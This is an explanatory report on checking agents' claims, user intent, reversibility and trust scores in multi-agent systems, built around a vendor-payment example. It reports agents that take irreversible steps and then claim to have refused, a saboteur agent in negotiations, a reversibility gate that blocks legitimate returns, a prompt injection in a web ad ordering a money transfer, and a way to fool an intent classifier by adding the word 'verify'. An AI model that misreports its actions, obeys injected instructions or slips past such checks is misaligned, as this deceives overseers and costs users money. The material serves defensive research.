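An agent can check many claims against an official record. For example, the payment agent can look up the delivery in the warehouse system instead of relying on the invoice agent's summary. This works only if the record is independent of the claim. If the invoice agent can also edit the vendor file, a forged account number may end up in both its claim and the file, and comparing the two won't reveal the forgery.

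When a coding agent reports that all tests pass, another program can rerun them on a clean copy of the code. The result doesn't depend on the agent's report, but it covers only what the tests check. The tests also have to come from somewhere the agent can't edit.

Agents can make such checks easier by attaching evidence to each handoff. Wang and colleagues propose that a handoff should identify the exact item and its version, what actually changed, what must stay the same and what is still unresolved. Adapted to the vendor payments, a record could look like this:

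```
claim        invoice 7731 is payable, €1,840
evidence     purchase order 2209, delivery record 5518
versions     vendor file 17, delivery record 3
checked      amount, account number
unresolved   invoice lists 40 boxes, delivery record lists 38
```

The drafting agent can open the delivery record, and the payment tool can check whether the vendor file is still version 17. The last line records a doubt that "invoice valid" would have hidden. The claims in the record remain unverified until somebody follows the references. Wang and colleagues require the receiving agent to do this itself rather than rely on a completion message. They tested the handoff format only with fixed inputs, so there is no evidence yet on how well working agents would fill it in.

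Another model can follow the references. Sauron, a system described by Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, grades finished work against a list of requirements:

1. An investigating model searches the final files and the log of the agent's actions. For each claim it wants to use, it gives the exact place where the evidence is.
2. A separate checker retrieves that evidence. A program compares exact values, and a model that receives only the claim and the passage judges anything that needs interpretation.
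3. Sauron accepts a verdict only if claims that passed this check support it, and saves it with a receipt listing the evidence.

In one example, an agent had to update a spending report and replied only that it had done so. The report gave a total of $1,147 for Amazon purchases, but the account data the agent had retrieved gave $1,832.48.

The researchers compared Sauron's verdicts with people's judgments of 2,586 requirements from 100 office-style tasks. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of unmet requirements a system finds with the share of its reported failures that are correct. Sauron scored 0.96 out of 1, while a judge that used the same underlying model but read only the agent's final answer scored 0.65. In a separate test with planted faults, Sauron caught 97% of them and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean versions.

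These results are strong, but they depend on a detailed list of requirements, about 26 per task. Sauron also costs about $3 per task and works on finished runs, so a finance department would have to run it on the completed batch before payment. It compares the agent's work with the data the agent had, so a report that accurately copied forged account data would have passed.

### Auditing a chain of delegated work

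When several agents have worked on a task in turn, finding where a false claim came in requires a reliable record of their messages. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) studies systems without a coordinating agent, in which each agent does part of a task and passes the rest to another. In the paper's protocol, every agent signs its message and includes a *hash*, or fingerprint, of the previous one. Nobody can then rewrite an honest agent's message or change what came before it without breaking the chain of signatures and hashes.

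An auditor first checks the signatures and hashes. The software then turns the history into a plain summary of what each agent received, did, produced and passed on, and a language model reads the summary to find the agent responsible. This second step is necessary because an agent can sign a false result as easily as a true one.

Across 13 kinds of misconduct, the auditor's list of suspects included the responsible agent 98% of the time on average. In the hardest case, where the false information was in an intermediate result, it did so 83% of the time. Average precision was lower, at 83%, mainly because some violations implicate both the sender and the receiver of a message, and the signatures don't show which one is at fault. The model took about three seconds per audit, and the signatures added almost no running time.

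However, the auditing model was told that an attack had taken place and had to name one agent. The 98% therefore measures how well it identifies a culprit when there is one. The researchers didn't measure how often it would accuse an innocent agent after an honest mistake or a run with no problems. A company would need to know that rate before using the model to screen every payment batch.

The instructions also made a large difference. Across seven kinds of misconduct, the responsible agent was found 64% of the time with a simpler prompt from earlier work on ordinary failures, and 96% of the time with the researchers' own prompt.

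People also find it difficult to trace a failure to its cause. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark of failed multi-agent runs, three annotators familiar with such systems read complete logs and identified the agent and the step that caused each failure. Their initial agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They reached unanimous answers only after discussion. An auditor's verdict on a complicated run is therefore better treated as a lead than as proof.

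An audit can use only the evidence that somebody kept. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) describes agents at different healthcare providers that refer a patient, order a scan and return the result. The system stores each signed message with the receipts and proofs of delegation that the policy requires. It has to create these at the time, because nobody can produce a trustworthy receipt afterwards. *A2A-CaseVerify* (2026) then checks whether the stored evidence forms the complete path that a final claim needs. This check reveals a missing scan order, but the path can be complete even if somebody misread the scan.

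## Can a check tell whether an action is what the user wanted?

A payment can be unwanted even if every claim behind it is true. Suppose all fourteen invoices are correct and the user approves batch 52, mistakenly thinking that it leaves out the paper supplier, with whom the company is in a dispute. The signatures, permissions and account numbers are all valid. To stop the payment, a check would have to detect a conflict with an intention the user never wrote down.

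### Why intent has no final test

*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) separates two questions that developers often combine under the word "verified". One is whether an action follows the rules, such as a spending limit. Software can calculate beforehand that a payment will stay under the limit, and confirm it afterwards from the bank's records.

A system can estimate beforehand whether an action is what the user wanted, but Bhatia and Neuman argue that no later observation can settle the question, because nobody can observe what the user had in mind. Feedback is a poor substitute because a user may be happy with an early payment that earned a discount, even though they would have refused it if asked first. Intent also has no formal definition, so a program has nothing exact to compare the action with.

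Bhatia and Neuman's example of misleading language is the name of Verifiable Intent, an open standard from Mastercard and Google for purchases by agents. The standard cryptographically ties a purchase to limits on the amount, merchant and time. It also carries the user's open-ended instructions, but isn't presented as enforcing them. Bhatia and Neuman accept the engineering but worry that the name will lead auditors and users to think the harder problem of verifying intent is solved. They want systems to report whether an action passes the rules and, separately, an estimate of whether it matches the user's intent, labelled as uncertain.

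The argument rules out certainty about what the user wanted, but not good evidence. If the user wrote "nothing goes out until I've approved it", that instruction is enough to show that a payment without approval was unwanted. Checking is difficult when a request can be read in several ways, as many could in the tests by Yang and colleagues.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) argue in *SoK* that nobody can fully verify an agent's behaviour in advance. They rely on Rice's theorem, a result from computability theory. According to the theorem, if some programs have a property of behaviour, such as "never deletes a file", and others lack it, no program can correctly determine for every possible program whether it has that property.

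The proof uses an agent instructed to simulate another program and delete everything if that program finishes. The agent is safe exactly when the other program runs forever. A perfect safety checker could therefore determine whether any given program will ever finish, which Alan Turing proved no program can do.

A validator can still protect the files by refusing the deletion call when the agent makes it, without having to predict that call. Shi and colleagues object that a harmless step, such as listing a folder, may prepare for a harmful one that a check on the first step can't foresee. But the harmful step needs its own call, which the validator also checks. The objection is stronger when every call is permitted and only the combination does harm.

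*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) shows that if a rule forbids an action, watching a program run will reveal any violation, but no set of checkable rules can clear every safe program in advance without also clearing an unsafe one. If a rule requires every customer to get an answer eventually, watching can't even confirm every violation, because the answer might still come. A time limit makes all such rules checkable, although in the worst case the check takes about as long as running the program. The theoretical obstacle rarely mattered in simulations with 2.2 million random programs, and it came mainly from programs built to defeat the checker.

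So Rice's theorem is a weak argument against checking one proposed payment. The theorem also applies only to properties with an exact definition, and Bhatia and Neuman say they don't rely on it. Unlimited computing time wouldn't be enough for a validator to determine whether the user had meant to pay the paper supplier.

### SentinelAgent's seven properties

SentinelAgent, a system for US federal agencies, puts both kinds of check into one design. Patil (2026), in *SentinelAgent*, describes a central service that issues a signed token for every delegation and enforces seven properties. For the vendor payments, they would mean:

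| Property | Requirement | How the service checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority narrowing | No agent passes on a permission it lacks | Compares lists |
| Intent preservation | Each subtask fits the user's request | Estimates with a language classifier |
| Policy preservation | The original rules stay attached at every handoff | Compares lists |
| Traceability | Every payment leads back to the user | Follows linked fingerprints |
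| Containment | A cancelled chain can't make further payments | Looks up the token's status before each high-risk call |
| Permitted calls | An agent calls only the functions listed for its task | Compares lists |
| Permitted outputs | An agent returns only listed types of output | Compares labels |

The six checks other than intent are deterministic. The intent check has three steps. First, a filter rejects subtasks that contain suspicious words such as "exfiltrate". Next, a small classifier judges whether the subtask contradicts the user's goal. Finally, the service overrides a finding of contradiction if the subtask contains ordinary work words such as "verify" or "calculate" and no suspicious ones. The override reduces false alarms, but an attacker might exploit it by adding "verify" to a harmful request.

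Patil argues by analogy with Rice's theorem that the intent check can't be deterministic, and acknowledges that there is no formal reduction. Eight ambiguous task descriptions illustrate the problem better. For instance, "Compile veteran outreach data for partner organizations" could mean supporting veterans or selling their data to insurers. The classifier returned "neutral" for all eight, and still did for six after further training. Eight examples can't prove that no better method exists, but when the same words fit both purposes, a checker needs more information than the description contains.

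### What SentinelAgent's tests establish

Patil checked the six deterministic properties with a *model checker*, a program that explores every state a formal description of a system can reach. It found no violations in 2.7 million states. This is good evidence that the design follows its own rules within the modelled limits, but it doesn't verify the software that implements the design or show that someone has listed the right functions for each task. Patil left intent out of the model because intent is probabilistic.

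In separate tests of the intent check, the original classifier detected 1.7% of malicious subtasks. After training on 190 examples of government delegation, it detected 88.3% in cross-validation, which tests a model on examples held back from its training. But when attackers carefully reworded their requests, the intent check missed 20 of 23.

The full system caught all 150 attacks in Patil's benchmark and blocked none of the 366 harmless cases. But the checks on calls and outputs caught all 150 without the intent check, so this result provides no evidence that estimating intent helped. Patil lists 88.3% as the trained classifier's detection rate on this benchmark too, but no whole number of attacks out of 150 gives that percentage, so the figure probably comes from the cross-validation. Patil designed both the attacks and the defence, and built each type of attack so that at least one check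 could catch it.

These checks still don't cover an attack that uses a permitted call, returns a permitted type of output and sounds harmless. An early payment from batch 52 could fit that description if the payment agent already had a token for it.

### How an imperfect estimate can help

An uncertain estimate can still be useful. If a model estimates a 70% chance that the user wanted a payment, the system can ask the user before sending it. The more harm a mistake would do, the higher the estimate should be before the system acts without asking.

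Let $q$ be the estimated probability that the user wants an action, $L$ the loss if it runs and the user didn't want it, and $c$ the cost of asking. Running the action without asking has an expected loss of $(1-q)L$. If the user always answers correctly, the system should act alone only when this is no more than $c$, which gives

$$q \ge 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

If asking costs €1 of the user's time, the required confidence for some hypothetical actions would be:

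| Action | Loss if unwanted | Required confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Create a draft batch that the user can delete | €5 | 80% |
| Send a payment that the bank can recall for a fee | €20 | 95% |
| Send a payment that nobody can recover | €1,840 | 99.95% |

Shi and colleagues propose a similar scheme that divides a trust score by a risk score and, depending on the result, runs the action, asks the user or refuses. Irreversibility is one of three factors in the risk score. In their example, a hidden instruction in a web advertisement tells an agent to transfer money. The ratio is 0.027, far below the required 1.5. But Shi and colleagues chose the numbers by hand, and they gave the transfer the maximum risk score of 1, so even perfect trust would produce a ratio of only 1, still below 1.5. The example therefore doesn't test whether the ratio can distinguish a wanted transfer from an unwanted one.

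Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves a limit on such estimates. In a fixed setting, for any given rate of missed violations, there is a minimum rate of false blocks. No combination of judges can get below that minimum using the same information, though more information can lower it. For the vendor payments, asking the user which suppliers to leave out could therefore help more than having a third model read the same messages.

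### Reversibility as the main guide

Bhatia and Neuman want to base the threshold mainly on reversibility, because it determines whether a mistake can be remedied. But the size of the loss also matters. An irreversible payment of €2 may do less harm than a change to the payroll system that takes a day to reverse.

In simulations by Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, 14.75% of tasks had a harmful side effect when the system concentrated its checks on the actions most likely to fail. The rate fell to 7.02% when the system also considered consequences and reversibility. It was 15.53% when the system could only recheck actions, and could not test reversible ones in a sandbox or send irreversible ones to a person. A simpler ranking, by probability of failure times consequence, had a slightly lower rate of 5.82% but sent 45% more actions to people.

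Zhang and colleagues assumed how well each check works. Their simulated approver prevented 96% of failures, whereas the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment let most of the dangerous commands through. Much of the benefit could disappear if approvers performed like those testers.

If an action is hard to reverse, that is a good reason to ask the user before taking it, but a poor reason to refuse it outright. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested a gate that blocks changes unless it finds a good enough way to reverse them. Average task scores rose in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and type of work. In the shop tasks, the gate mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, which customers may well have requested. In the airline tasks, a version that recognised almost no ways of undoing an action improved scores about as much as the full version, so the gains may have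 come simply from blocking more changes.

Someone also has to decide what counts as reversible. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, drafted reversibility ratings for 536 tools on a five-level scale. When Sufi reviewed a sample with help from an AI model, only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the draft, and most of the other new ratings were stricter. Some differences depended on whether an outsider might already have seen the change. Deleting a public message doesn't make the people who read it forget it. Restoring an old copy of a file can also erase a colleague's later work.

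The question has to come before the action. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reports that agents sometimes take an irreversible step and then claim to have refused.

### Setting a threshold from user feedback

To use the 99.95% threshold, a company would need to know that payments with that score are wanted that often. Even with perfect information about past payments, this takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,840 are unwanted, it would need $n$ payments in a row without a single unwanted one, where

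$$\left(1-\frac{1}{1840}\right)^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \approx 5{,}500$$

A developer can adjust the threshold only by comparing estimates with outcomes, but approvals and complaints measure what users tolerate, which isn't always what they wanted. Bhatia and Neuman call this the *calibration paradox*. If users approve almost every prompt and the developer counts each approval as proof that the action was wanted, the estimates will look more accurate than they are and the threshold will be too low. Raising it creates more prompts, which users may then read less carefully.

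Statistical guarantees still depend on knowing which past actions were unwanted. Zhang and colleagues tested a rule that takes the average harm from past actions, adds a margin for chance, and accepts a threshold for blocking actions only if the total stays below a set limit. With 40,000 simulated records, the margin was still about 0.01 on a harm scale from 0 to 1. The simulation recorded which actions had failed and how much harm they did, but a finance department has no such list of unwanted payments. Ray adds that blocking changes what an agent proposes next, so a threshold chosen from recorded actions may perform differently once it is used to block new ones.

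A company could collect better evidence than approval clicks. It could ask users to write down their limits before a task, then have another person compare a sample of actions with those limits before anyone knows the results. It could also put obviously wrong test payments into the approval queue, with the payment function disconnected, to measure how often approvers notice. The first method would measure whether actions match stated limits, and the second would measure how attentive approvers are. Neither would measure intent directly, and none of these studies used either method to set an intent threshold.

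For irreversible payments, always requiring approval is more realistic than a 99.95% threshold. An intent estimate can still mark the payments in the batch that the user should read most carefully.

### When a correct refusal costs the user money

Asking and refusing can also do harm. Bhatia and Neuman describe a user who tells an assistant agent to secure a rental apartment. The agent is allowed to pay a holding deposit and send the required documents, but nothing else. The deposit takes the apartment off the market but is lost if the application isn't completed. The agent pays it and then hands over to the letting agency's agent, which demands the user's complete bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor detects that this exceeds the permission and stops the whole process, so the user may lose the deposit.

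The monitor has correctly protected the data, but the user loses the deposit and the apartment and receives an error message. A person handling the application could have negotiated with the agency, or decided the apartment was worth the loss of privacy. Bhatia and Neuman conclude that the system should offer the user that choice before it abandons the application. They propose a short summary of what is complete, what the system has reversed, what is pending and what can't be undone.

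Bhatia and Neuman's example is hypothetical, and they give no evidence of how often such losses occur. The example also partly supports narrower refusals, since the monitor could withhold the bank history and keep the application open while it contacts the user. That helps only if the user answers before the agency's deadline, and Bhatia and Neuman acknowledge that they have no solution for a user who is asleep or offline.

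*Cordon* (2026) instead delays irreversible effects until the system can check the task as a whole. That would work for the vendor payments, because the system can check the whole batch before sending any money. It wouldn't help with the apartment, because the agency wants the deposit before it starts checking the applicant.

### Compensating actions

If a process fails after some steps have taken effect, the system may be able to reverse them. A *saga*, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced for databases in 1987, pairs each step with a *compensating action*. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this to teams of agents. If a flight booking fails, for example, it cancels the related hotel and train bookings.

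For one vendor payment, the pairs could be:

| Step | Compensating action |
|---|---|
| Reserve €1,840 in the budget | Release the reservation |
| Mark the invoice as scheduled | Restore its earlier status |
| Send the payment | Ask the supplier for a refund |

If the payment fails, the system restores the invoice's status and then releases the money. If a later step fails after the payment has gone out, the system first asks the supplier for a refund. The supplier can refuse, so this request gives much weaker protection than the other reversals.

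Rewinding the agent and trying again is risky because the agent may write a slightly different request and pay twice. *ACRFence* (2026) describes a system that logs irreversible calls. If the agent repeats one after a restart, the system returns the recorded result without running the call again. If the recipient has changed, it blocks the call. This protection also depends on a judgment of meaning, since a language model decides whether two requests are equivalent.

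### Putting the remedy in the token

Chang and Geng store compensating actions in the workflow plan. Bhatia and Neuman object that an agent at another company may never receive the plan, only the capability token. They propose adding the remedy to the token when the system issues it. A token for reserving money could look like this:

```
may do       reserve up to €1,840 for invoice 7731
if cancelled release the reservation
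```

The agent that reserves the money would then also have the instructions and the authority to release it.

Bhatia and Neuman have proposed such a token but haven't built or tested one. A payment token may expire after a few minutes, but the need for a refund may appear days later, so the remedy would have to outlast the permission. If the system cancels a token because an attacker controls the agent, someone else has to carry out the remedy. If services check tokens offline, the system has no immediate way to tell every agent that a task has failed. Bhatia and Neuman also leave open which company would be legally responsible for the remedy.

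There is little evidence on recovery in general. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes software that runs compensating actions for agents' tool calls, but one benchmark used to test it contained only read operations, so that benchmark couldn't measure how well the software reversed side effects.

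### Does easy recovery weaken earlier checks?

Bhatia and Neuman worry that reliable recovery would make developers less careful. If the system can easily reverse a mistake, a developer may lower the confidence an agent needs before acting so that it prompts users less often. Economists call this *moral hazard*, the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears the consequences.

In the formula above, a smaller loss $L$ justifies a lower threshold, so it makes sense to let an agent create draft batches freely if users can delete them. But the developer may set the threshold too low by leaving out losses that fall on others. A refund may look like no loss to the developer, while the supplier has to process it and the finance team has to correct the accounts.

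Nobody has measured this effect in multi-agent systems, and Bhatia and Neuman present it as a hypothesis. They note that researchers still dispute a similar claim that seatbelts and better brakes lead people to drive less carefully. To test the hypothesis, a company could compare how often agents take unwanted actions, including those the system later reversed, before and after it introduces automatic recovery.

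The proposed remedy is to record every recovery permanently against the agent that caused the failure, even if the user lost nothing. This would preserve evidence that a successful reversal might otherwise hide. But if a bad record reduces an agent's future work, its developer has a reason to avoid triggering recovery, even when the user needs it.

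## Can agents learn from experience which other agents to rely on?

A permanent record of an agent's failures could also help other agents decide how closely to check its work. If the invoice agent has been right about 200 earlier invoices, the drafting agent has some reason to accept its report on the next one. A *trust score* condenses such a record into a number. The classical methods for computing trust scores come from research in the early 2000s on online markets and networks of trading programs.

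### The beta estimate

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a score for traders who don't know each other. For an agent with $r$ good outcomes and $s$ bad ones, it is

$$\text{score} = \frac{r+1}{r+s+2}$$

This is the best estimate of the agent's success rate if every rate seemed equally likely at the start. A new agent gets $1/2$. An agent with 8 good outcomes and 2 bad ones gets $9/12 = 0.75$. An agent that fails its first task gets $1/3$ instead of zero, so a short record can't produce an extreme score.

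However, an agent can score highly and still cause a large loss, because the formula counts right and wrong outcomes without weighting them by the money involved. Suppose the invoice agent is right about 1,000 invoices of €10 each and then wrong about one of €50,000. Its score is $1001/1003 \approx 0.998$, although the company has lost five times the total value of the invoices the agent handled correctly.

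Fraudsters can exploit ratings. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by praising each other and making honest sales. The buyer became suspicious just before paying.

The same paper contains two partial remedies, one of which is to weight outcomes by value. If every €10,000 counts as one outcome, the thousand small invoices together count as a single success and give a score of 0.67. The large failure counts as five failures and lowers the score to 0.25. An agent then takes longer to earn a good score, but the score still falls only after the loss.

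The other remedy is to gradually forget old outcomes. Before adding each new outcome, the system multiplies the old counts by a factor such as 0.9. The total evidence then levels off at the equivalent of 10 outcomes, so even a flawless record gives a score of at most $11/12$, or about 0.92. One failure lowers that to 0.83. Ten more successes raise it to 0.89, so forgetting also benefits an agent whose failures are rare but serious.

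### Confidence and second-hand reports

A newcomer and an agent that has failed 50 of 100 tasks both score 0.5. *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) distinguishes them by also measuring confidence, the probability that the true success rate lies within a chosen distance of the score. For a distance of 0.1, confidence is 20% for the newcomer and about 96% for the other agent.

When a TRAVOS agent has too little confidence in its own estimate of another agent, it asks others about their experience with that agent. These sources may be mistaken or lying, so it compares each one's earlier reports with what happened afterwards. The less accurate those reports were, the closer it moves the source's new report to 0.5. If a source reports 0.9 and has an estimated 25% chance of being accurate, the report becomes $0.5 + 0.25 \times (0.9 - 0.5) = 0.6$. TRAVOS also counts fewer observations than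 an unreliable source claims to have made, because a liar could otherwise outweigh everyone else by claiming thousands.

In simulations with 20 sources, half of them lying, TRAVOS's estimates improved as it learned which sources to ignore. A version of the beta system that discards unusual opinions didn't improve. When all the sources lied, both methods did worse than giving every agent a score of 0.5.

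FIRE (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2004) combines four kinds of evidence about another agent: direct experience, rules about roles, reports from witnesses, and references that the other agent supplies. References are easy to obtain, but an agent will present its best ones. FIRE takes its treatment of direct experience from REGRET, an earlier model that keeps separate ratings for matters such as price, quality and delivery, and gives recent ratings more weight. In a simulated market, agents using FIRE gained about 40% more than agents using a rival model, SPORAS. All the agents in that market reported honestly, so the result doesn't cover lying witnesses.

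### Scoring messages with a model's attention

Language-model agents exchange text, so a system can also judge each message before anyone knows how the task turned out. He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *To trust or not to trust*, describe a trust management system that does this using *attention*, the weights with which a language model draws on different parts of its input. It works in four steps:

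1. A separate model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the message together with the task and the earlier conversation. The system condenses the model's attention to the message into 32 numbers.
2. Six small statistical models convert these numbers into six probabilities: that the message is false, inconsistent, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written.
3. If any probability exceeds its threshold, the system discards the message.
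4. The system adds the result to the sender's record. If it has flagged more than 80% of an agent's messages over the last 20 queries, it removes the agent.

He and colleagues trained the six models on over 20,000 messages, each with at most one of these faults. They tested the system on small teams of agents that answered questions, solved maths problems and wrote code while under attack. It caught 77% to 90% of malicious messages, compared with 50% to 68% when GPT-4o rated the messages directly. It also flagged 7% to 10% of messages when there was no attack, and raised the teams' error rate on those tasks by up to 4.1 percentage points.

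Keeping a record for each agent worked even better. The system removed every attacking agent and no honest ones. One attack, which made the team refuse its task, succeeded in 74% to 95% of cases without the system and in at most 2.5% with it.

These attackers misbehaved throughout, which is the easiest pattern to detect from a record. An agent that sends one false message in ten would stay far below the 80% limit, and in the vendor-payment example, one undetected false message could be enough to cause harm. If attackers behave well at first, He and colleagues expect the message filter to catch them once they start misbehaving, but they leave testing this to future work.

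The system is also weakest at detecting factual errors, the fault that matters most for payments. A message with a forged account number can be clear, relevant, consistent and well written, so only the factual-accuracy check could catch it. At the chosen threshold, that check flagged 91% of false messages but also 33% of harmless ones. The researchers therefore send uncertain cases to another model with access to Google Search. Searching the web can settle a question about physics but not which account a supplier gave the company.

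### Remembering where an agent was reliable

An agent may be good at matching invoices and bad at reading contracts. Σ-Mem (pronounced "sigma-mem"), which Feng, Yang and Poria (2026), in *Σ-Mem*, developed, therefore records what kind of task each outcome came from. It represents every task $k$ as a list of numbers $\phi_k$, and stores $c_k = +1$ if the agent's answer was right and $-1$ if it was wrong. The agent's score for a new task is in effect

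$$\text{score} = \eta \sum_k \gamma^{\,a_k}\, c_k\, (\phi_{\text{new}} \cdot \phi_k)^2$$

Here $a_k$ is the number of tasks since that outcome, $\gamma$ is a factor below 1 that gives older outcomes less weight, and $\eta$ sets the size of each update. The product in brackets measures how similar two tasks are, from 0 for unrelated tasks to 1 for tasks of the same kind. Because the formula squares this product, an outcome from a task with a similarity of 0.5 counts a quarter as much as one from a task of the same kind.

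Σ-Mem also records which agents tend to be right or wrong together, which helps to distinguish independent agreement from shared mistakes.

Feng and colleagues tested Σ-Mem with three small models, chosen for their strengths in maths, answering questions from documents, and coding. A central model had to pick one of their answers. In the hardest test, the previously reliable agent was usually no longer reliable. Without Σ-Mem, the smallest central model kept favouring the same agent and got 46.2% of tasks right, but with Σ-Mem it got 71.1% right. Four larger central models gained between 3 and 12 percentage points.

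When half of the history favoured one agent and half favoured others, four of the five central models scored 2 to 4 points lower with Σ-Mem than when they judged the answers without it. Σ-Mem gave them confident but poor advice based on contradictory outcomes.

On six benchmarks from other fields, weighting the agents' votes by their scores gave about 61% correct answers, compared with 59.1% for a simple majority vote. The gain was small, but choosing agents well could not have added much more, since picking the best agent for each type of question with hindsight gave 60.8%.

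### Knowing whom to trust is not enough

A correct score helps only if agents act on it. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested this with TASMAN, a series of 20 negotiations among the same five agents. In each one, the agents had up to 15 rounds to agree on a project, and a deal needed four of the five votes. One agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. A deal that would satisfy the other four always existed, and they could pass it without the saboteur's vote.

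After each negotiation, the agents updated their scores for one another. These scores were all they could carry over to the next one. The researchers compared three ways of forming them:

- For the beta method, the model counts specific good and bad events in the transcript, such as a compromise that another party confirms or an unexplained reversal of an earlier endorsement. Ordinary software then computes the score, with a forgetting factor of 0.9.
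- For the rubric method, the model calculates five set measures, such as how often an agent's rejection sank a deal that was one vote short, and chooses how to weight them.
- For the free-form method, the model chooses its own criteria. In practice, it mostly rewarded consistency and willingness to compromise, and gave obstruction little weight.

The agents identified the saboteur quickly. By the fifth negotiation in the main setting, they ranked it below everyone else in at least 82.5% of assessments. Over the whole series, free-form scores worked best for Gemini 2.5 Flash (about 98%) and worst for Grok 4.1 Fast (75% to 89%). The rubric showed the opposite pattern. The beta method was never the best but always reached at least 89%, so it is a sensible default for a developer who doesn't know which method suits a model.

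Yet when the agents received only the scores and a general definition of trust, no method significantly increased the number of agreements. The researchers then gave Grok agents the same scores with instructions on how to use them in proposals and votes. In a setting with one hard bargainer among the four honest agents, this changed the results considerably:

| How agents formed the scores | Agreements with scores only | Agreements with the same scores and instructions |
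|---|---|---|
| Beta | 35.5% | 66.0% |
| Rubric | 37.0% | 65.0% |
| Free-form | 45.0% | 61.5% |

Without any scores, Grok agents reached agreement in 45.5% of these negotiations. Sarker and colleagues define the *trust-agreement gap* as the difference between the agreement rate a model achieves with a given set of scores and the highest rate it could achieve with the same scores under any instructions. Since nobody can try every instruction, the gains in the table, 16.5 to 30.5 points, are lower bounds on this gap.

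The gains required both accurate scores and instructions for using them. With all scores fixed at 0.5, Grok agents reached agreement in only 49.0% of these negotiations, despite having the same instructions. Agents given random scores also did worse than those given real ones.

In many of the failed negotiations, an honest agent proposed a deal that suited all the honest parties, but the saboteur and one hard bargainer both rejected it. This happened in about 90% of failed negotiations with Gemini agents in the main setting, and in up to 48% of those with Grok agents. The agents' private reasoning shows that the hard bargainer usually knew who the saboteur was, but almost never realised that its own vote was decisive because the saboteur was certain to vote no. One agent trusted the proposer but turned down a deal worth 77 points because it hoped for one worth 92.

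Instructions didn't help every model. With two hard bargainers, the gap for Grok was only 3.5 to 8 points, which could be due to chance. Gemini's agreement rate hardly changed with instructions in either setting, because its agents often disregarded the scores when casting a deciding vote. Two other reasoning models, from OpenAI and DeepSeek, already reached agreement in over 94% of negotiations without scores, so they had little room to improve.

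The size of the gap may be different for paying an invoice than for bargaining, but the same problem could arise. If the drafting agent's prompt includes a score of 0.6 for the invoice agent, a developer still has to specify whether the drafting agent should accept the invoice, open the delivery record or ask the user, and then test whether the agents do so.

### Who decides whether an outcome was good?

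All these scores depend on somebody labelling past outcomes as good or bad. On eBay, buyers and sellers rated each other. Research cited in *Distributed Reputation Management for Electronic Commerce* (Yu and Singh, 2002) found that these ratings were almost always positive, and that the two sides seemed to return favours and retaliate.

If another model grades the work, its errors enter the score. Suppose an agent is right in a share $p$ of cases, and the grader accepts all correct work but also a share $f$ of wrong work. The recorded success rate will then approach

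$$p + (1-p)f$$

If an agent is right 60% of the time and its grader misses half of all errors, the agent will appear to be right 80% of the time. Collecting more outcomes makes the system more confident in this figure without correcting it.

The grader can also rank a weaker agent above a better one. If the grader misses half of an agent's errors, an agent that is right 80% of the time would score 90%. But if the first agent, which is right 60% of the time, runs on the same model as the grader, the grader may miss 90% of its errors. The first agent would then score 96% and look more reliable.

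TASMAN's beta method limits the grader's discretion by having it count listed events while software calculates the scores. Even so, the models reported much less negative evidence about the saboteur than positive evidence about the honest agents. In the main setting, the saboteur's average score stayed between 0.42 and 0.51, close to the score a new agent starts with, while honest agents reached 0.75 to 0.80. The saboteur's score was low only relative to the honest agents' scores, so a rule that distrusts agents scoring below 0.4 would usually have missed it.

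Σ-Mem avoids grading errors because its right-or-wrong labels come from the benchmarks' answer keys. It also gets a label for every agent on every task, including agents whose answers it didn't use. A company that sends each invoice to just one agent would find out only whether that agent was right. An agent with a low score might get no more work and so have no chance to improve its record.

Feng and colleagues also tested the system with labels for 5% to 100% of the tasks, and accuracy rose with the share of tasks labeled. This matters for companies because they often learn the correct answer late or not at all. For example, a supplier that never received its money may complain weeks after the payment.

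The score is mainly useful for reducing future checks, since a company that checks every invoice against the truth doesn't need a score to decide about those invoices. After a long good record, for example, the company could check only one invoice in ten, chosen at random. If the agent then started making mistakes, an average of nine wrong invoices would go through before a check caught one. Whether that is acceptable depends more on the size of the invoices than on the score.

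### New kinds of task and updated models

A good record in one kind of work is weak evidence about another. Teacy and colleagues recommend assessing an agent separately for each kind of obligation, as REGRET does with price and delivery. Each score then rests on fewer outcomes. An agent that had processed hundreds of domestic invoices correctly would have no record with foreign ones when the first arrived.

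Σ-Mem's similarity measure gives related experience a little weight. Central models with Σ-Mem did better in 27 of 30 pairings of a model with an unfamiliar benchmark. However, Σ-Mem kept receiving correct labels during these tests, so part of the gain may come from learning on the new tasks.

An agent can also change while keeping the same name, because its developer may replace its model, rewrite its prompt or give it different tools. Outcomes from before the change may then be a poor guide to how the agent behaves now. Teacy and colleagues acknowledge that TRAVOS assumes agents behave consistently over time, and that this assumption is unsafe in many cases.

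Forgetting old outcomes helps a score adjust when an agent changes, but the adjustment is still slow. Suppose an update makes an agent with a long flawless record fail every task. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, its beta score falls below 0.5 after seven failures. Without forgetting, an agent with 1,000 successes would need 1,001 failures. Σ-Mem's poor results with a divided history suggest that the period just after a change is especially difficult, because old and new outcomes then contradict each other.

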